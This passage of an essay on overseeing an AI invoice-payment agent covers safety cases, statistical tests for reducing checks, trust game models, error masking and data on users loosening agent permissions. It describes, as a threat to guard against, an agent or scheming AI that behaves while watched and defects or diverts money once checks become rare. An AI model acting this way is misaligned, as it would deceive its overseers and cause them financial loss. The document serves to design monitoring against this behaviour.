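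A refund also protects the firm only if the vendor can pay it. If one fault affects all of the vendor's customers in the same week, they will all claim at once, and the vendor may not have enough money to pay them. If the contract covers only errors reported within 30 days, the firm will bear the cost of any it discovers later.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes such rigour hard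 to achieve.

Under the proposal, the case would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model and how it monitors it. OpenAI also set out a procedure for approval, which 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes:

- Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case, and the training team has to respond to it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
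- The run pauses automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time.
- The company has a plan to pause every affected run at once if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

The dissenting report is probably the most useful of these for an ordinary firm, since the people who want to use an agent are badly placed to find the flaws in their own argument. The veto is weaker than it looks, because the leaders who hold it work for a company that profits from finishing the run. OpenAI would also give an internal oversight body access to the case and let auditors verify it. Zvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be a large improvement on current practice if fully implemented.

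The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only one stage of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A firm that licenses an agent still has to write its own safety case, because the developer doesn't know what the agent will be able to access in the firm's systems.

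The invoice firm could make its case on one page. It might claim that the agent can't divert more than $15,000 to new accounts before somebody notices. As evidence, it would cite the bank's written confirmation of the daily limit and a record showing that clerks have always completed their reviews within three days. The firm should also state what would make the claim false, such as a clerk going on leave without a replacement.

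### A checklist for approval

The person who approves the delegation should be able to confirm the following:

- The firm has written down its expected loss, the chance of exceeding its loss budget and the most it could lose, with the evidence for each figure.
- A system that the agent can't change enforces the hard cap, and somebody has tried to get around it.
- Clerks check at least a share L/(qB) of the ordinary payments and every payment that could use up the budget alone.
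- One named person can stop all copies of the agent at once, and the agent pauses automatically if nobody answers an alert by the deadline.
- The agent needs a person's permission for any action that the firm can't undo.
- The contract says who pays for errors, including harm to outsiders, and how soon each side must report them.
- Somebody with nothing to gain from the approval has written the case against it.
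- The approval expires if the vendor updates the agent or the firm gives it new permissions or a new kind of invoice.

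## Reducing monitoring as evidence accumulates

The firm doesn't know the agent's error rate when it approves the delegation, so it should begin by checking every invoice. If the error rate turns out to be only 0.5%, this wastes $12,000 a month. The firm will therefore want to check less once it has good evidence that the error rate is below 0.83%, where checks cost more than they save. However good that evidence is, the loss budget still sets a minimum checking rate.

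### What clean checks can establish

Suppose a clerk checks n invoices chosen at random and finds no errors. Each check has a probability qp of finding one, so the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − qp)ⁿ.

If p is 0.83%, the chance of a clean record falls to 5% after 398 checks. About 400 clean checks therefore put the error rate below 0.83% with 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a rate of 0.83% or more would produce such a record at most one time in 20. The chance that the agent is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the firm believed beforehand.

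A test that allows no errors is also hard for a good agent to pass. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 17% chance of getting through 398 checks with no errors found. The firm can make the test fairer by taking a larger sample and allowing some errors. In each row of this table, an agent with an error rate of 0.83% has about a 5% chance of passing.

| Checks | Most errors the clerk may find | Chance that a 0.5% agent passes | Chance that a 0.2% agent passes |
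|---|---|---|---|
| 398 | 0 | 17% | 49% |
| About 1,400 | 5 | 40% | 96% |
| About 2,260 | 10 | 56% | Over 99% |
| About 3,900 | 20 | 77% | Over 99% |

A firm that starts by checking every invoice completes the largest test, 3,900 checks, in about 12 days. Checking a careful agent wastes $1.20 an invoice, so this test costs about $4,700, much less than a month of unnecessary checks. An agent that skims invoices, with an error rate of 3%, has about a 1 in 54,000 chance of passing even the smallest test.

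The firm needs far fewer checks if it can assume that the agent either reads carefully or skims. Suppose it starts by considering the two equally likely. Checking everything stops being worthwhile once the probability of skimming falls below about 13%. A check comes back clean with probability 0.973 if the agent skims and 0.9955 if it reads carefully, so each clean check multiplies the odds of skimming by about 0.977, and 82 in a row are enough to reach that threshold. Each error found multiplies the odds by six, which cancels out about 78 clean checks. But the firm has little basis for assuming that a new agent can have only these two error rates.

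All these figures depend on the catch rate. If tired clerks catch only 45% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 398 clean checks rises from 0.83% to 1.7%. The sample must also resemble future invoices, and a clean record from March may be weak evidence about year-end credit notes.

An agent that opposes the firm presents a harder problem, because it may start diverting money only when the checks become rare.

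### Trust and the partner who waits

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models this problem with evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy those who do well. Two players play many rounds, and in each round they both choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Checking whether the other player cooperated reduces a player's payoff, normally by 0.25.

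The players use five strategies:

| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates and never checks |
| Always defect | Defects and never checks |
| Tit-for-tat | Checks every round and copies the partner's last move |
| Trust-based cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner has cooperated a set number of times more than it has defected, then cooperates and checks with probability a |
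| Trust-based defector | Cooperates until it reaches the same threshold, then always defects |

If a check reveals a defection, the trust-based cooperator returns to tit-for-tat and checks every round for the rest of the game. In the standard version, the threshold is three, a is 25%, and a game lasts 50 rounds on average.

Once trusted, the defector exploits the cooperator until a check exposes it. If n rounds remain, this lasts on average for

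(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a rounds.

With a checking rate of 10% and 50 rounds left, the defector gains about 10 unpunished rounds. If each check had a 90% chance of detecting the defection, it would gain about 11.

Waiting to defect isn't always profitable, though. With these payoffs, the defector earns about 20 from its 10 rounds of defecting and nothing afterwards, while a partner that kept cooperating would earn 50. Over 50 rounds, defecting earns more only if the other player checks less than about 3% of the time. With 16 or fewer rounds left, it earns more even if the other player checks 10% of the time.

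Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players who tend to copy more successful players and occasionally try a different strategy. The trust-based cooperator was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by up to about 0.3. When checks reduced it by more, players who always defect were the most common. Longer games helped the trust-based cooperator. When games lasted about 20 rounds and the stakes were 1,000 times higher, the trust-based defector was by far the most common, because a single betrayal gained so much.

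The trust-based cooperator also did badly if it checked too rarely after reaching the threshold. When checking took little effort, this even reduced overall cooperation. The results support reducing checks on small, repeated payments, but not on a rare payment so large that an agent could gain by waiting for it before cheating.

Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, added accidental mistakes. Between two tit-for-tat players, one mistaken defection sets off retaliation that can last for many rounds. A trust-based cooperator doesn't notice mistakes in rounds it doesn't check, so cooperation can continue. The trust-based strategy remained common even when 5% of moves were mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the game described above, it increased cooperation most when 2% to 3% of moves were mistakes. Reducing *a* from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in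 games with less temptation to defect, but lowered it in the prisoner's dilemma.

An invoice agent doesn't retaliate when a clerk corrects it, so the firm loses $400 and gains nothing by overlooking a mistake. But the firm shouldn't permanently return to full checking after one ordinary error, which is what the model's cooperator does, because even a careful agent makes some errors.

The model's threshold of three is also far too low for invoices, because a skimming agent would pass three checks 92% of the time. Perret and colleagues note that their model fixes the threshold and the checking rate in advance and doesn't let a player regain lost trust. They compare the trust-based defector to a scheming AI, which appears to share its developers' goals during training and pursues other goals once they stop watching closely. They suggest calibrating the model with results from experiments on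 controlling AI. Until someone does, the model gives the firm a reason to keep making random checks, but the firm can't use it to decide how often to make them.

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, applied the same idea of trust to the users and developers of AI systems. In their model, making a system safe costs the developer c, and releasing an unsafe one brings a penalty v. If users never check, the developer gains by making the system safe only if v is greater than c. Users who do check stop using an unsafe system after one round, so the developer also loses their future business.

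If every system is safe, users who don't check do better than those who do, so users may stop checking. A developer can then profit from an unsafe system if the penalty is too small. Bashir and colleagues find that systems are both safe and widely used only when penalties exceed the cost of safety and users still check occasionally. Their model treats each developer as either safe or unsafe throughout, so it doesn't cover a developer that becomes careless after gaining users' trust.

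### When corrections hide the agent's errors

When clerks check every invoice, they correct most of the agent's mistakes before the money leaves. If the firm judges the agent by the final payments, it will overestimate the agent. With full checking, a skimming agent's error rate of 3% appears as 0.3% in the final payments, well below 0.83%. If the firm then stopped checking, the error rate in its payments would rise to 3%.

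Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this problem masking. In his main example, the agent's measured success rate is 0.667 before correction, and a reviewer catches 70% of its errors. The success rate after correction is

0.667 + 0.333 × 0.70 = 0.90.

Azevedo defines a masking index as the second rate divided by the first. Here it is 1.35, so the agent appears 35% more successful than its own record supports. Part of this gap arises because his formula gradually discounts old evidence towards zero, which lowers the estimate of the agent's success rate to 66.7%, when the true rate in the example is 80%.

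Masking can get worse when several agents work in sequence, because each receives corrected work from the one before. In Azevedo's simulation of a five-stage chain, the index rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the last. In another simulation, a policy based only on corrected results gave agents 36% too much authority.

*Minimal Oversight* is a single-author preprint, and its main tests are simulations built on the same assumptions as its theory. In these simulations, the agents never adapt to the reviewer, and the reviewer's catch rate never changes. Even without the simulations, the basic problem follows from simple arithmetic whenever a reviewer corrects errors before anyone counts them.

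The firm can fix this by recording the agent's original decision and the clerk's correction separately. It can then estimate the error rate by dividing the number of errors found by the number of checks and by the catch rate, which is the share of errors that clerks notice. If clerks find 14 errors in 500 checks and their catch rate is 90%, the estimated error rate is 14 / (500 × 0.9), or about 3.1%. To measure the catch rate, the firm can slip some invoices with known errors into the clerks' work and count how many they notice.

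### How users of deployed agents loosen their checks

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It originally asked the user to approve each action by default, though users could choose to approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined its interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
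|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift from new users approving each step to experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users also interrupt for reasons other than checking the agent's work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

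Anthropic's data on its own staff provide some evidence that looser supervision can be justified. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded. Anthropic also notes that some users may have turned on automatic approval simply because they preferred it to the default, and that software is easier to test than work in law, medicine or finance.

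Later data are less reassuring about human approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off. The high approval rate is not itself a fault, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

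The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the consequences than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, if the firm's clerks were as inattentive as these testers, 398 clean checks would show only that the agent's error rate is below 5.5%.

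Smaller studies suggest why people approve so much. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). They warned that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and advised against treating them as stable preferences.

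If trust simply means less monitoring, all these users trust their agents, but that doesn't show whether their trust is justified. A user who monitors less after watching the agent succeed 1,000 times counts the same as one who monitors less because they are tired of checking.

The invoice firm should therefore base any decision to check less on its recorded findings, never on a clerk's habit of approving everything. The decision should cover only a limited class of invoices, such as bills under $1,000 from regular suppliers. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a similar restriction, in which "Always Allow" applied to the agent's use of a tool only within a stated boundary.

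### When to restore checks

Suppose the agent passes its test and the firm reduces its checks to 500 a month, or 5% of invoices. The firm needs some checks to find out if the agent starts to skim, even though the earlier cost comparison favors none for a careful agent. The 500 checks waste $600 a month if the agent stays careful, while undetected skimming would cost the firm $78,000 a month more than full checking. Over ten years the waste comes to $72,000, so the checks are worth making even if they only shorten one lapse in that time by a month.

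The firm also needs to decide in advance how many findings should bring back full checking. At 500 checks a month, a careful agent produces 2.25 findings on average and a skimming agent 13.5. This table compares three alarm levels:

| Found errors that trigger the alarm | False alarms at p = 0.5% | Alarms at p = 1% | Missed alarms at p = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19% of months | 66% of months | Under 0.1% of months |
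| 6 | 3% of months | 30% of months | 0.8% of months |
| 8 | 0.2% of months | 9% of months | 4% of months |

An alarm at six findings works well for telling careful reading from skimming, but it usually misses a decline to a rate of 1%. A second alarm, set at 21 findings over six months, or 3,000 checks, catches that decline about 90% of the time and sounds falsely about 4% of the time.

Staying within the loss budget may require more checks than the alarm does. At a 5% checking rate, a skimming agent makes 133 errors on average before the clerk finds the sixth, and those errors cost about $53,000. To keep the average loss within a $20,000 budget, the firm would have to check 13% of invoices, or 1,333 a month. If it then restarted the count after every 500 checks instead of every month, the 3% false-alarm rate would apply to each batch of 500, and a careful agent would set off the alarm about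 once every 14 months.

If the firm responds to an alarm by checking every invoice for two days, a false alarm costs only about $2,000. In those two days, the clerk would find about 18 errors if the agent is skimming and about 3 if it is careful. The firm might therefore prefer the more sensitive alarm, which goes off at four findings. It could then stay within the $20,000 budget while checking 8.9% of invoices instead of 13%, which would save about $1,300 a month. The extra false alarms, about one every three months, would use up less than half of that saving.

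A single payment to an account that isn't on file should still restore full checking immediately, because it is the closest equivalent in this example to the defection that ends trust in the game.

The period just after a reduction in checking is especially informative. If clerks find more problems per hundred checks after the firm halves its checking rate, the agent may be responding to the lower risk of detection. The comparison is valid only if the clerks check as carefully as before and the agent can't predict which invoices they will choose.

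Software should restore the checks automatically, because a busy manager may dismiss the findings. Claude Code, for example, returns to manual approval after its automated check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. At the invoice firm, after the fourth finding, the payment system could hold every payment until a clerk has checked it.

Gradual decline calls for scheduled reviews as well as alarms. Azevedo estimates how long an agent can work before it needs attention by dividing its margin above the required quality by the rate at which its quality declines. If the invoice agent's error rate starts at 0.5% and rises by 0.05 percentage points a month, it will reach the limit of 0.83% in about seven months. In Azevedo's simulations, the estimates were about 20% too long, so the firm should schedule its review before then. The method also works only if the decline is steady, and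 a software update can change an agent suddenly.

### When to start the count again

A record of past checks covers one version of an agent doing one kind of work. When the vendor updates the model, the new version may read invoices differently. The old record shows that the vendor has produced a good agent, but the new version may have an error rate of 3%.

Combining the two records could hide such a change. Suppose clerks checked 3,900 invoices under the old version and found 18 errors, then checked 400 under the new one and found 11.

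| Record | Checks | Errors found | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3,900 | 18 | 0.51% |
| New version | 400 | 11 | 3.1% |
| Both together | 4,300 | 29 | 0.75% |

The combined estimate is still below 0.83%, although the version now making payments is well above it. After an update, the firm should therefore go back to checking everything and start a new count. It can first repeat the earlier test on old invoices to catch ordinary faults quickly.

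If the vendor updates the agent every month, repeating the test of 3,900 invoices after each update takes about 12 days a month and wastes about $4,700 each time if the agent is careful. This is still cheaper than checking every invoice all month, but the firm might do better to pay the vendor to keep one version unchanged for longer. The contract should at least require the vendor to announce updates, so that the firm knows when to start a new count.

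A new kind of task also needs its own count of checks, because an agent that reads domestic bills well may misread foreign currencies or credit notes. If only 100 foreign invoices arrive each month, the firm must check every one for four months to reach 400 checks. Until then, it should keep checking them all or have staff process them instead.

Changes to the agent's instructions, permissions or connected software can have the same effect as a new version. If the firm starts letting the agent edit suppliers' bank details, the agent's earlier record contains no evidence of how it uses that power. A change of clerks affects the catch rate but not the agent, so the firm can keep the earlier findings. It should still measure the new clerks' catch rate before relying on their clean checks.
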